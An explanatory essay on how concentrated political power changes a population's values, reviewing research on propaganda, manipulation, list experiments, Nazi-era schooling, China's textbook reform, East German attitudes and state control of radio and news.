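# How concentrated power can change a population's values

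## What it means to change a population's values

A population's values are what its members broadly care about, such as order, freedom, family, faith or equality, and how much weight they give to each. These values shift in every society through migration, prosperity, religion and argument, mostly without anyone directing the change. Rulers have long tried to direct some of it through schools, newspapers, broadcasts and public ceremony. Political scientists, economists and philosophers study how far rulers succeed, how long the results last and when the attempt wrongs the people it reaches. AI safety researchers have taken up the same questions because AI systems now talk with millions of people.

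In a hypothetical country, a strong ruler proposes a law that would let police hold suspects for a year without trial. In January, 30% of the public tell pollsters they approve of it. In December, after eleven months of speeches, broadcasts and arrests, 70% do. Four different things could explain the increase.

When more citizens say they support a law allowing long detention, their values may have changed, so that they now put public order ahead of personal liberty. Or their factual beliefs may have changed. They care about liberty as much as they ever did, but the evening news has persuaded them that a wave of bombings is coming and that long detention would stop it. Or hardly anyone may have changed their mind, and citizens who dislike the law say they like it because they fear the police could learn their answers. Political scientists call this preference falsification. Citizens may also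 misjudge one another. Each hears only approval in public, concludes that nearly everyone else approves, and goes along.

More than one of these explanations can apply at once, and misjudging what others think contributes to the rest, because a person who believes she is alone in her doubts may hide them or sincerely give them up. But the explanations call for different remedies. If false news changed people's views, accurate news can change them back. If people hid their opposition out of fear, it can surface within days once the fear lifts. If they misjudged what others think, a trustworthy count of opinion would correct them. A changed value can survive all of these remedies, and the people who now hold it may see no reason to change back.

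### Values, preferences, beliefs and judgement

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who has spent decades measuring values across cultures, describes them as desirable goals that carry emotion and that people apply across many situations (Schwartz, 2022). This breadth distinguishes values from attitudes. An opinion about the detention law concerns one law, while the value of security also affects how people think about borders, savings and whom to marry. Schwartz counts ten broad values, which he thinks are probably universal, and holds that people differ in how they rank them. Pursuing some values works against others. For example, security, conformity and tradition conflict with self-direction and stimulation. On this view, a population's values can change because people rank the same values differently, without acquiring new ones.

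A preference is narrower than a value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats it as a subjective comparison, of the form "this person prefers X to Y", and separates it from matters of fact. But preferences between policies depend on facts too, which decision theorists account for by multiplying how much an outcome matters by how likely it is. Suppose a citizen puts the harm of a bombing at 100 and the loss of liberty under the law at 10, and thinks the law would prevent one bombing with probability *p*. She supports the law when 100*p* is greater than 10, or when *p* is above 10%. If the news raises her estimate from 5% to 20%, she starts supporting the law, though her values haven't changed. She also starts supporting it if her estimate stays at 5% but the weight she gives to liberty drops from 10 to 4, because 100 × 0.05 = 5, which is more than 4. A pollster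 would record the same "yes" in both cases, so that answer alone doesn't show whether her values changed.

Value drift is a lasting change in what a person or population cares about, whether or not anyone intended it. A fall in the weight citizens give to liberty is value drift if it lasts. The term is used in AI safety, and Dakara, in a short entry on the forum LessWrong, applies it to both people and AI systems. Dakara's human example is a person whose beliefs evolve with experience. This blurs the distinction between beliefs and values, because a citizen can revise her estimate of a danger without any change in what she cares about.

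Judgement is the ability to weigh evidence and reasons, notice mistakes and revise. Damaging it differs from changing any one opinion. A citizen with a false belief about bombings can still drop it when no bombs go off. But if she has stopped trusting every source, including her own reading of what she sees, she has lost the means of correcting that belief and later ones, and a poll about the detention law would not detect the loss. The economist Konstantin Sonin thinks some official lying damages judgement in this way. *Why Authoritarian Governments Tell Obvious Lies*, published by CDDRL, a Stanford research centre on democracy, summarises his view that the liar's main aim is to lower people's trust in information overall, so that bad conditions at home seem safer than the uncertainty of change. Gaslighting does the same on a small scale. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics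 of Manipulation* (2018) gives the example of a man who makes a woman doubt her own judgement so that she will rely on his advice.

### Propaganda, manipulation and their neighbours

Older definitions of propaganda describe it as working through its content, by changing what the audience thinks. *Authoritarian Propaganda* (Huang and Chen, 2026) begins with the political scientist Harold Lasswell, who in 1927 called propaganda "the management of collective attitudes" through the manipulation of significant symbols. Garth Jowett and Victoria O'Donnell, whose definition is the most widely cited today, describe it as a deliberate and systematic effort to shape perceptions and direct behaviour. The philosopher Jason Stanley says propagandists use language to undermine rational deliberation.

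Research on authoritarian states over the past two decades has made that definition look too narrow. Citizens who privately scoff at a slogan may still take a city full of posters as proof that the government is organised enough to put them up and strong enough to punish anyone who tears them down. Local officials repeat slogans to show loyalty to their superiors. A broadcast may change a viewer's guess about what her neighbours think without changing her own opinion of the ruler. Beliefs about what other people believe are called higher-order beliefs, and Huang and Chen include them in a new definition. They define propaganda as deliberate communication by political actors to shape what people believe, or what they think others believe, through the content or the mere act of communicating, with the goal of changing attitudes, behaviour or institutions.

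For example, the Washington Post's *How popular is Putin really* reports that Russian authorities were staging pro-war rallies within days of the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, and that state media regularly ran stories about the president's rising approval ratings. Those stories would be propaganda even if the ratings were accurate. The definition also covers ordinary election advertisements and health ministry posters, so calling something propaganda doesn't establish that anyone was wronged.

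Manipulation is influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgement. Argument engages judgement by offering reasons that the listener can examine and reject. Coercion changes a person's options but leaves their judgement alone. A civil servant who must endorse the detention law or lose her job may reason flawlessly in deciding to sign. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz wrote that manipulation, unlike coercion, does not interfere with a person's options but "perverts the way that person reaches decisions, forms preferences, or adopts goals". A broadcaster who shows footage of the same bombing every night for a year, and never mentions how rare bombings are, could fairly be called manipulative.

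Philosophers have not agreed on a more precise definition of manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sorts most accounts into those that see it as bypassing reason, as trickery, or as pressure short of coercion, and each leaves out cases that another includes. The trickery account leaves out nagging and peer pressure, where the target knows what is going on, and the pressure account leaves out misdirection. If "bypassing reason" means every non-rational influence, it includes graphic warnings about smoking, which few people would call manipulative. Peer pressure is hard to classify when it is applied to a whole population. A government that publicises true approval figures hides nothing and threatens nobody, but it may still win agreement by making dissenters feel alone.

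Education is harder to classify than argument or coercion. Teachers have to select what to teach, and the choice of which accurate facts to present can be manipulative. Huang and Chen describe a reform of China's high-school curriculum between 2004 and 2010. Students who studied the new curriculum knew more about China's political institutions, viewed its governance more favourably and were more sceptical of unconstrained democracy and free markets. The economist Davide Cantoni and his colleagues, who ran the original study, suggest that the added facts, as well as the ideological content, may account for part of the persuasion. To judge whether such a textbook educates or manipulates its readers, one would need to know what it leaves out and whether pupils can safely question it, as well as whether each sentence is true.

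### What concentration adds

Parents, preachers and advertisers all influence values, usually in competition with one another. Power is concentrated when one person or small group can shape the lives of many with few effective checks, which can happen without a dictator. *New 80k problem profile* (2025) introduces an article by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours on the risk that AI lets a small group amass unchecked power over everyone else. In an interview with the organisation, Rose Hadshar, who wrote the article, imagined a United States where people still vote and are growing rich, while a few oligarchs shape the information they receive and their ideological commitments.

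Most obviously, concentrated power can make many sources give the same message. When a newspaper, a teacher and a television presenter all say that bombings are coming, a listener may reasonably count three witnesses, even if all three are repeating what one office told them.

Concentrated power also removes rival sources of news. Huang and Chen report a model by Sergei Guriev and Daniel Treisman in which citizens know that official news is slanted but still learn from it, because it carries some information about the leader's competence. In that model, propaganda works best on people who have no other source. In a model by Scott Gehlbach and Konstantin Sonin, a government that slants the news too heavily loses the audience it wants to influence. That limit depends on citizens having another source of news or something else to do.

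A regime that controls schooling can influence people for years, starting before they have settled views. According to the political scientist Agustina Paglayan, the effect depends on how long the regime controls the curriculum and how closely it monitors teachers.

Control over feedback gets less attention, and it may matter most when the ruler is wrong. Talgatova (2026), in *Information Control in Autocracies*, points out that autocrats must manage the information they receive as well as the information they release, since they need to know what elites intend and what the public resents. These needs conflict, because a ruler who punishes complaints hears fewer of them, and subordinates eager to look loyal are unreliable at reporting failure. If the detention law is filling prisons with innocent people, the ruler may still see a poll showing 70% approval, because the journalists and judges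 who would ordinarily expose the problem are under the ruler's control.

### How researchers measure the change

The cleanest method is a randomised experiment. Chance decides who receives an influence, so later differences between the groups come from the influence and not from who chose it. *Misperceived Social Norms* (Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2020) used this method to study how people misjudge each other's views. The researchers anonymously asked 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh whether women should be allowed to work outside the home. 87% of the men agreed, but about three-quarters underestimated how many others in their session had agreed. The researchers then told a random half of the men the true number.

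Every man could next choose between a gift card and signing his wife up for a job-matching service. Among those who heard nothing, 23% chose the service, compared with 32% of those who heard the true number. Three to five months later, 16% of the wives of men who had heard the number had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6% of the other wives. Most of these men had supported women working outside the home from the start, so the larger change was probably in what they thought other men would accept. In a separate national survey, men who rarely discussed the subject with friends and relatives misjudged other men's views by much more, which suggests that a ban on public discussion could make such errors larger.

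Researchers can't randomly assign half a country to grow up under a dictatorship, so they look for natural experiments, which are historical events that exposed some people and not others to an influence in a way close to chance. They often compare birth cohorts, the people born in a given span of years, with those born earlier or later. Suppose one province adopts new textbooks while its neighbour keeps the old ones. Years later, in the province with the new books, 52% of adults who started school just after the change support the ruling party, compared with 40% of those who started just before. In the neighbouring province, the figures for the same age groups are 45% and 40%. The gap between the age groups is 12 points in the first province and 5 in the second, so the estimated effect of the textbooks is 7 points. This estimate is valid only if the gap would have been the same in both provinces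 without the new textbooks, and researchers spend much of their effort defending assumptions of that kind.

All these designs rely on people answering honestly, which they may not do under repression. One partial solution is the list experiment. In January 2015, political scientists had interviewers read some Russians the names of three politicians and ask how many they supported, but not which ones. Other respondents heard the same three names plus Vladimir Putin. The first group supported 1.11 politicians on average and the second 1.92. The difference of 0.81 implies that 81% supported Putin, close to the 86% who said so when asked directly.

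*Is Putin’s popularity (still) real* (Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues, 2023) reports a repeat of the exercise in June 2022, four months into the full-scale war. Support for Putin was 84% when respondents were asked directly and 63% when the list was used. Respondents apparently undercount when a list gets longer, whoever is on it, so the gap may not be due to lying. Support for Fidel Castro, whom few Russians have any reason to fear, also fell, from 54% to 40%. Frye and colleagues conclude that Putin was probably about as popular as the polls indicated.

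The invented jump from 30% to 70% has a real counterpart in the surge in Putin's ratings after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, though scholars disagree about how sincere the new support was. In *Authoritarian Rallying as Reputational Cascade*, Hale (2021) used a list experiment and interviews with the same people before and after the surge. He concluded that three-quarters of those who rallied to Putin were dissembling at least to some degree, as television and social media made support seem expected. Greene and Robertson also surveyed the same people before and after the annexation, but in *Affect and Autocracy* they describe a broad emotional shift and real enthusiasm. Hale's figure is somewhat uncertain because a similar list used by Frye and colleagues in 2022 lowered apparent support for Castro by 31 points, which suggests that the method itself can understate support. It is unclear how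 much this flaw affected Hale's survey, and his repeated interviews provide separate evidence.

In *Endogenous Popularity*, Buckley, Marquardt and colleagues (2023) report four surveys of Russians from 2020 and 2021. They gave respondents the same true figure, that roughly two-thirds of the public supported Putin, but told some that this was a strong and stable majority and others that it was lower than in recent years. The favourable wording had no detectable effect. The unfavourable wording cut support by 6 to 11 points, and a list experiment showed a similar drop. Any undercounting of opposition should affect every group alike, so it cancels out when groups are compared. Some respondents seem to have sincerely thought less of Putin after learning that his support had fallen.

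## Schools and youth movements, and how long their lessons last

Children can't avoid school the way adults can avoid a government newspaper, because the law requires them to attend. The state approves the books, and exams reward pupils who remember what was in them. A child who spends five hours a day in class for 190 days a year receives 9,500 hours of lessons in ten years, which is more time than most adults spend listening to a politician in a lifetime.

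Children also have little to check the lessons against. They don't remember an earlier government, and they have read few books besides the ones the school gave them. They easily believe what a teacher says about history and foreigners because the same teacher has always been right about spelling and fractions.

Governments sometimes say openly that they want to use this advantage. *Curriculum and ideology* (Cantoni, Chen and colleagues, 2017) quotes a 2004 memo in which China's cabinet, the State Council, called the socialisation of young people an "important and urgent strategic task". In Nazi Germany, racial teaching spread from biology into every other subject. *Taught to hate* (Voigtländer and Voth, 2015) reproduces a mathematics exercise in which pupils had to calculate the percentage of "aliens" from the country's population and its number of Jews. Young Germans also had to join the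 Hitler Youth, whose official training handbook devoted 45 of its 105 pages to racial ideology.

It is harder to show that pupils believed what they were taught and kept believing it. They can memorise a slogan for an exam and forget it a week later. Most older studies of indoctrination found few systematic effects. Researchers also struggled to isolate the effect of schooling, because a regime that rewrites the textbooks usually takes over the newspapers and the police in the same few years.

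### Germans who grew up under the Nazis

In 1996 and 2006, the German General Social Survey, a regular national poll, asked people seven questions about Jews. Voigtländer and Voth (2015), in *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany*, analysed the answers of about 5,300 respondents with German parents and grandparents in 264 towns and cities. They counted someone as a "committed" antisemite only if that person scored 6 or 7 on a seven-point scale on each of three questions: whether Jews have too much influence in the world, whether they are partly responsible for their own persecution, and whether they exploit their status as victims for financial gain. About 4% of the sample met this definition.

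Among people born in the 1930s, who were between 6 and 15 when the war ended, the share was about 10%, more than double the share among those born in the 1920s or 1940s and about three times the share among those born after 1950. The share generally fell from the oldest respondents to the youngest, but the 1930s cohort was far above that trend, so age alone does not explain its higher level of prejudice.

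The economists then used a regression to compare people who were alike in other recorded respects, such as sex, education and how they saw the economy. People born in the 1930s were 5.8 percentage points more likely to be committed antisemites than other respondents, whose rate was 3.6%. Many of those other respondents grew up in a democracy. When the comparison includes only people born before 1950, the estimate drops to 3.9 points, which is still large for such extreme views.

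Average attitudes changed less. On a scale from 1 to 7 that combined all seven questions, the 1930s cohort scored 0.35 points higher than other respondents, who averaged 3.15. About nine in ten of the cohort were not committed antisemites by this definition, at least half a century later. Growing up under the Nazis seems to have made the typical person somewhat more hostile to Jews while more than doubling the number of extremists.

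The effect also depended on where people lived. Between 1890 and 1912, several parties with an exclusively anti-Jewish programme ran for the German parliament and won over 40% of the vote in a few districts. Voigtländer and Voth matched those results to the modern survey. In the third of places where the parties had done worst, just over 2% of respondents of all ages were committed antisemites, compared with nearly 8% where the parties had done best.

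This local difference was larger among people born in the 1930s. Where the antisemitic parties had won no votes, the estimates imply that they were about 4 percentage points more likely to be committed antisemites than their neighbours of other ages. Where the parties had averaged 10% of the vote, the gap was about 8 points. So the regime made some converts in places with no visible tradition of prejudice, and about twice as many in places that had one.

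Voigtländer and Voth attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to accept claims that fit what one already believes. But a child born in 1932 could not remember the elections of the 1890s, so parents and neighbours must have passed the prejudice down. Perhaps the lessons stuck because children also heard them at home. An earlier working paper, *(Re-) Shaping Hatred* (Voigtländer and Voth, 2012), found that a Nazi upbringing had a much weaker effect in areas where left-wing parties had been strong, which fits either explanation.

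Both men and women born in the 1920s had more negative average views of Jews, but only the women were also more likely to be committed antisemites. The result for men is puzzling because they had so much Nazi schooling. A boy born in 1925 was eight when Hitler took power and twenty when the regime fell, so he had far more of it than a boy born in 1937.

Voigtländer and Voth think that many of the most fanatical young men had died before the survey. Such men often volunteered for the Waffen-SS, the Nazi party's own combat force, which had especially high casualties. They show that in places with more antisemitic activity before and during the war, fewer men born in the 1920s survived to enter the sample. The result for women also supports this explanation. If they are right, the survey understates how far the regime had radicalised these men by 1945.

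The study cannot separate the effect of schooling from that of everything else that happened to children born in the 1930s. They also lived through bombing, hunger and defeat, and many lost their fathers. The number of radios, cinema seats and Nazi party members per head in a town did not predict how much more antisemitic its 1930s cohort was, so Voigtländer and Voth infer by elimination that schools and youth organisations caused most of the difference. Schools and the Hitler Youth operated everywhere, so there are no towns without them to compare.

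The views of the youngest members of the cohort are especially hard to attribute to schooling, since a child born in 1939 had barely started school when the war ended. Voigtländer and Voth reply that children show ethnic bias even before school age, and they cite Alfons Heck, a former Hitler Youth leader, who recalled being taught nationalist ideas every day at five and six. Parents who had absorbed the propaganda could also have passed it on to their children.

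Younger Germans may also hide antisemitic views more carefully, having grown up in a country where expressing them was taboo. That could exaggerate the difference between the 1930s cohort and people born after 1950, but it wouldn't explain why the 1930s cohort was also more extreme than older Germans.

### New politics textbooks in China

China's curriculum reform of 2004 to 2010 provided a cleaner test of the influence of textbooks. Provinces introduced the new high-school politics textbooks in different years, and only for pupils starting high school. Two pupils from the same street, a year apart in age, could therefore spend three years studying different books and preparing for exams based on them, while living under the same government and with access to the same news.

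In spring 2013, Cantoni and colleagues surveyed nearly 2,000 undergraduates at Peking University who had started high school between 2006 and 2009. They modelled each student's answer to a question as a sum:

answer = province + starting year + *β* × new books + individual variation

The first two terms account for differences between provinces and between year groups. "New books" equals 1 for students who used the new textbooks and 0 for the rest, so *β* is the effect of the textbooks.

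This comparison would be misleading if something else had changed in each province just as the new books arrived and had affected only the incoming pupils. The researchers found that attitudes were not already drifting among pupils in the last years of the old books, and that the results held when they accounted for school spending and changes of provincial leader. They also showed students pictures of textbook covers, and about 94% picked the one that their province and starting year predicted.

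The new books used the word "democracy" 282 times, up from 11 in the old ones, and "election" 120 times, up from 2. Mentions of "market economy" fell from 208 to 67. New passages said that China's government draws its authority from the rule of law, that political participation is orderly only under the Communist Party's leadership, and that markets left alone bring waste and instability.

The researchers measured changes in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely students' answers vary, to put different questions on one scale. A rise of a quarter of a standard deviation would move a student from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile.

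| Attitude or behaviour | Change in standard deviations | Clearly more than chance? |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in government officials | +0.25 | Yes |
| Belief that officials are public-spirited and bribery is rare | +0.16 | Yes |
| Belief that China is democratic | +0.21 | Yes |
| Doubt about unconstrained democracy | +0.16 | Borderline |
| Avoiding stocks and bonds | +0.21 | Yes |
| Inclusive view of ethnic minorities | +0.06 | No |
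| Concern for the environment | −0.16 | No |
| Political activity, such as voting | +0.08 | No |

The share of students sceptical of free markets also rose, by 8.7 percentage points. Trust in banks, charities, foreign investors and people in general did not change, so the books had not made students more trusting overall.

Cantoni and colleagues also calculated persuasion rates, the share of people who adopted a view because of a message, among those who would not otherwise have held it. The median rate across the questions was 8%, and the rate was above 20% for more than a quarter of them. For comparison, they cite an estimate of 3 to 8% for the American channel Fox News.

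The changes were mostly in students' beliefs about how China works, such as whether officials take bribes or whether the country is democratic. A student can change her mind about these things and still care as much about honesty and self-government. Scepticism of markets and of unconstrained democracy is closer to a change in values, although it also depends partly on what students expect markets and voters to do.

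The government had also wanted to strengthen national identity, a sense of unity among ethnic groups and concern for the environment, which are closer to values in the strict sense. It had no clear success with any of them. The phrase "Chinese ethnic group" went from one appearance to 100, but students' sense of identity barely changed. Environmental attitudes shifted slightly away from the government's goal. Cantoni and colleagues suggest that students saw environmental protection as a threat to economic growth, which the government also wanted them to value.

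Students might have learned only which answers are safe. The researchers tried to discourage safe answers by running the survey privately online and avoiding questions that looked like exam questions. More cautious students, who would have the most reason to give safe answers, did not respond to the new books differently from other students. The answers also varied widely, and under both sets of textbooks, most students rated their trust in local government at 3 or lower out of 5.

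Another limit is that only 18.6% of those invited completed the survey. When the team later persuaded 347 of the others to fill in a paper version, 8 of the 12 main measures moved in the same direction as in the original survey. The results were quite different for political activity and for doubt about unconstrained democracy. The finding on doubt was already borderline, so it needs particular caution. Peking University students are also exceptionally good at learning textbooks, though they have a reputation for liberal and critical views that might make them harder to persuade than other pupils.

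The oldest students had left high school about four years earlier, and the effects were about as strong for them as for the younger ones, so cramming for an exam can't explain them. No one knows whether the same people will trust officials more at fifty.

### Forty years of living in East Germany

Textbooks are only one of the ways a political system shapes people. Germany was divided into a communist state in the east and a capitalist one in the west from 1949 until reunification in 1990. Alesina and Fuchs-Schuendeln (2005), in *Good bye Lenin (or not?)*, found that after reunification East Germans favoured redistribution and state intervention more than West Germans did, even after accounting for economic incentives. The difference was largest among older people, who had lived under communism longest. It was shrinking, and the economists forecast that it would disappear within one to two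 generations.

The data came from a panel survey of the same households, repeated year after year. Respondents said who should provide financial security for families and for people who are unemployed, sick, old or in need of care. In 1997, former East Germans were between 14.8 and 17.8 percentage points more likely than West Germans to say this was only or mostly the state's job, depending on which of these groups they were asked about.

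By 2017, 27 years after reunification, those gaps had narrowed by only 4.4 to 11.5 points. For four of the five groups, most of the narrowing had happened by 2002. At its 2002 to 2017 pace, the gap over support for the sick would take another 98 years to close. That figure shows that convergence had nearly stalled, but it shouldn't be treated as a prediction, given how the first forecast turned out.

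The limited convergence between East and West Germans after 2002 came mainly from deaths and new arrivals in the adult population. Between 2002 and 2017, the gap in support for the unemployed fell by 6.8 points in the full sample, but by only 0.5 points among the 2,327 people who had answered in all three survey years. Individual East Germans had mostly kept their views. Some of the gap also closed because West Germans had moved towards favouring a larger role for the state.

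Becker, Mergele and Woessmann (2020), in *The Separation and Reunification of Germany*, dispute the assumption behind all of these comparisons, that East Germans would have been like West Germans without communism. The wartime Allies agreed on the dividing line in 1944, and it followed the borders of older German states and provinces. The people on either side already differed. In the December 1924 election, the Communist Party won 5.0% of the vote in the counties that later became part of West Germany and 9.9% in those that became part of East Germany. All left-wing parties together won 25.4% in the west and 40.6% in the east. The future East also had more industrial workers, more women in paid work and lower church attendance.

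Migration made the two populations still more different. Roughly one-fifth of East Germans moved west before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961. The people who left were better educated than West Germans on average, and later surveys found that they wanted a smaller role for the state. Around half a million people moved east, many of them probably sympathetic to communism. An East–West gap in 1997 could therefore reflect old political traditions and migration as well as communist rule.

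These differences make the raw gap a poor measure of communism's effect, but they don't easily explain why the gap was larger among people who had lived longer under communism, or why it narrowed between 1997 and 2002 even among people who answered in both years. There is no particular reason why a regional tradition that had survived since the 1920s would weaken once the country had a single government. Becker and colleagues accept that this evidence is strong. They conclude that communism certainly had some lasting effect on political preferences, but that many studies probably overstate it.

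The first survey also came seven years after reunification, when many East Germans had lost their jobs. Accounting for regional unemployment reduces the estimated East German effect by about a quarter to a third. Some East Germans may have wanted a strong state because of the hardship they had experienced under capitalism since 1990.

### Propaganda or experience

Communism can have a lasting effect on people's values through experience as well as propaganda, so the effect alone does not show that the regime persuaded them. An East German who wanted the state to support the unemployed may have taken the idea from a teacher, which would be persuasion by the regime, or she may have lived for twenty years in a country where the state did provide security, and thought it worked.

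Some studies reviewed by Becker and colleagues compare East Germans with one another, which helps because all of them lived under the same official doctrine. People near the border with West Germany had harder lives than most because the authorities moved whole villages and carried out frequent checks. After reunification, the successor to the ruling communist party won fewer votes there than elsewhere in the east, even though the border region had voted more heavily for the communists before the war. Bad experiences seem to have outweighed both propaganda and local tradition there.

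Official East German doctrine treated shares as the embodiment of capitalism, and decades later East Germans still invested less in the stock market than West Germans. But those who had lived with heavy pollution or religious repression invested more than other East Germans. So did those who had been unable to receive Western television. This is harder to explain, but they may have resented going without it.

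Good or ordinary experience can also change values. East German policy encouraged women to take jobs, while the West German system discouraged mothers from working full-time. After reunification, East Germans held more egalitarian views about the roles of men and women, with no sign of convergence. Support for women's employment was strongest in areas where women's employment had grown most. Daily life probably changed views at least as much as slogans did, but communism doesn't explain the whole difference, because women in what became East Germany were already more likely to work in 1925.

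*Long-lasting effects of socialist education* (Fuchs-Schündeln and Masella, 2016) tests the effect of East German schooling by comparing people who lived under the same system and differed only in how long they attended its schools. Children born just before the cut-off date for starting school began a year earlier than children born just after it, so by reunification they had had one more year of socialist education. That extra year made them less likely to earn a university degree and affected men's later careers. The study measured degrees and jobs, so it doesn't show whether the extra year made anyone more socialist.

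The Chinese study is the clearest evidence that lessons themselves change political attitudes, because its students used different textbooks while living under the same system. It found moderate effects after up to four years. The German studies found differences that lasted for decades, but they can't separate the effects of schooling from those of war, work, family and everything else that changed with the regime. Together, the studies don't show that textbooks alone can fix a generation's values for life.

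### What parents pass on

Parents can pass on a regime's influence after it has ended. Germans born in the 1990s never lived under communism, yet by 2017 those with at least one parent from the former East were more likely to favour state support for families and old people. For the other three groups the survey asked about, the differences were too small to distinguish from chance. Being born in an eastern state had no detectable effect after accounting for the parents' origin. The two influences are hard to separate, because the sample had fewer than 900 people and most of those born in the east had eastern parents. But parents' answers predicted their children's on all five questions.

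The Nazi case shows a similar effect on later generations. In towns where a large share of people born in the 1930s were committed antisemites, Voigtländer and Voth also found more antisemitism among people born after 1945, and even among those born after 1975. The pattern held after they accounted for how each town had voted before the First World War, so older local prejudice that persisted regardless of Nazi rule doesn't fully explain it.

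Friends and neighbours also passed on prejudice. Antisemitic traditions persisted more strongly in places where people said their friends agreed with one another about foreigners. Newcomers weakened these traditions. After 1945, millions of ethnic Germans fled west from the Red Army, and the authorities placed them wherever enough housing was still standing. In towns that received many of these refugees, Voigtländer and Voth found a weaker link between historical voting and modern attitudes.

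The same family ties can work against a regime. Heck later wrote that his generation's only hope was parents who had the courage to oppose the regime and pass that opposition on to them. He thought few parents did. A ruler who controls the schools still has to compete with parents, which may be why the Nazis wanted children in the Hitler Youth after school.

### Undoing the lessons

After the war, the Allies tried to reverse what the Nazis had taught. They licensed newspapers, rewrote school curricula and made citizens visit former concentration camps. Millions of Germans had to fill in questionnaires about their past, and hundreds of thousands lost their jobs or went to prison.

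Adults' views changed slowly. In the 1950s, more than a third of Germans still thought that no Jews should live in Germany, and a quarter had a high opinion of Hitler. Germans born in the 1930s spent part of their childhood in the reformed schools and their whole adult lives after Nazi rule, yet about 10% of them were still committed antisemites in the surveys of 1996 and 2006, compared with about 3% of those born after 1950. Germany reversed much of the Nazi effect within a generation, mostly by raising younger Germans differently. Schooling contributed to this, as did prosperity, democratic government and a strong taboo on antisemitism.

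Voigtländer and Voth think that some of the re-education did harm. Antisemitism in their surveys was lower in the former British and Soviet zones of occupation and higher in the American and French ones, even after accounting for prewar voting. They argue that the British concentrated on major perpetrators and seemed fairly even-handed, whereas occupiers elsewhere created lasting resentment by investigating and punishing large parts of the population. This is plausible, but there were only four zones, and they differed in many ways besides occupation policy. Becker and colleagues' objection to comparing East and West applies here too.

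Schooling can provoke resistance. Cantoni and colleagues cite the political economist Vasiliki Fouka's work on German-Americans in the early twentieth century. American authorities tried to speed up their assimilation, including by banning German from schools after the First World War, and Fouka found that the policy backfired. These children came from minority families who already had their own identity, which the ban openly attacked, whereas the Chinese textbooks mostly encouraged students to think better of a government they already lived under.

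Values can also fade when schools merely stop teaching them. German states ended compulsory religious education at different times, and *Can Schools Change Religious Attitudes?* (Arold, Woessmann and Zierow, 2024) compares pupils who had to take it with those who did not. People who went to school after the change were less religious as adults. They prayed less, went to church less and were less likely to belong to one. Parents and churches were still free to teach religion, so the compulsory lessons must have sustained some of earlier pupils' adult faith.

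## Broadcasting, censorship and control of the news

Adults can switch off a broadcast, and they have memories and opinions to compare it with. A government that wants to influence them through the news has to keep them listening and get them to believe at least some of what they hear. It can make claims they cannot check, such as a report of enemy missiles near the border. It can frighten them. It can report events accurately but take credit for the good ones and blame foreigners for the bad ones. It can also close or block rival sources, so that few people hear anyone dispute the official account.

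The effect of broadcasting on people's values is hard to measure because people who choose to listen to a station already differ from people who don't. To get around this problem, researchers have compared areas that receive a radio signal with areas where hills block it, and have studied sudden changes in who controls a station.

### Learning from news that people know is slanted

A viewer can learn from a channel she knows is biased, as long as its reports still depend partly on the truth. *Government Control of the Media* (Gehlbach and Sonin, 2008) models this idea mathematically.

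Suppose a government wants citizens to buy a bond that costs 1. The bond pays back 4 if the economy is strong and nothing if it is weak. Citizens think there is a 20% chance that the economy is strong, so the bond is worth 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 to them on average, and nobody buys it. The state channel always reports a strong economy when the economy is strong. When it is weak, the channel lies with probability *b*. After hearing a good report, a viewer who knows how often the channel lies should believe that

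chance of a strong economy = 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8*b*)

If the channel lies a quarter of the time in bad years, a good report raises her estimate from 20% to 50%. The bond is then worth 2 on average, so she should buy it. If the channel always lies in bad years, she learns nothing from a good report and her estimate stays at 20%.

Watching the news also takes up her evening. She gains 3 when the economy really is strong and loses 1 when the channel fools her, for an average gain of 0.6 − 0.8*b*. Citizens differ in how much they mind giving up the evening, so the audience shrinks in proportion to any fall in this average gain.

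| How often the channel lies in bad years | Chance of a good report | Viewer's belief after a good report | Average gain from watching | Average bond sales (honest news = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 20% | 100% | 0.60 | 100 |
| A quarter of the time | 40% | 50% | 0.40 | 133 |
| Half the time | 60% | 33% | 0.20 | 100 |
| Three-quarters of the time | 80% | 25% | 0 | 0 |

This government sells the most bonds by lying a quarter of the time. If it lies half the time, it loses so many viewers that it sells no more bonds than it would with honest news. If it lies three-quarters of the time, nobody watches.

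In Gehlbach and Sonin's model, a government slants the news more when it badly needs people to act, for instance before an election. It slants the news less when advertising is profitable, because bias drives away the viewers whom advertisers pay to reach. But profitable advertising also gives the government a reason to seize private stations and keep the revenue. Gehlbach and Sonin think this helps explain why the Kremlin took over much of the Russian media as advertising there grew.

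Real viewers don't know exactly how biased a channel is, and they often tune in for football or music, so a popular channel can keep its audience with worse news than the model allows. But viewers may still leave for something more enjoyable. VoxDev's *Prosperity without freedom?* reports that in China, a city's first commercial newspaper takes readers from the Communist Party's paper, which reduces the reach of the Party's propaganda.

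### German radio before and after Hitler took power

German radio changed its political slant twice in four years. Until 1929 it broadcast almost no politics. Then the democratic Weimar government began to air news and speeches that favoured its side and kept the Nazis almost entirely off the air. Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933 and took control of the stations. He had never had access to radio before, but he spoke on it 16 times in the five weeks before the March election.

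In *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (2015), Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues calculated radio signal strength in more than 900 districts. They compared changes in the Nazi vote in places with better and worse reception, after accounting for population, occupations, religion and earlier voting. Signal strength had no clear relationship with the Nazi vote in 1928, when radio was still apolitical, so what people heard probably caused the later differences.

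In September 1930 the Nazis won 18.2% of the vote, and the estimates imply that they would have won 22.3% without the government's broadcasts. In March 1933, with Hitler in control of the stations, they won 43.9%, compared with an estimated 41.0% without radio. Five weeks of Nazi broadcasting therefore produced about a quarter of the party's gain since the previous November. During those weeks the party was also arresting Communist leaders and attacking its opponents' meetings.

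By this estimate, the democratic broadcasts of 1930 had a persuasion rate of about 37%, compared with about 10% for the Nazi broadcasts of 1933. Cantoni and colleagues used the same measure for the Chinese textbooks. The 1933 campaign was shorter and aimed mainly at poor workers, who seldom owned a radio. It is also easier to dissuade people from voting for a party than to persuade them to vote for it, since they can stay at home instead.

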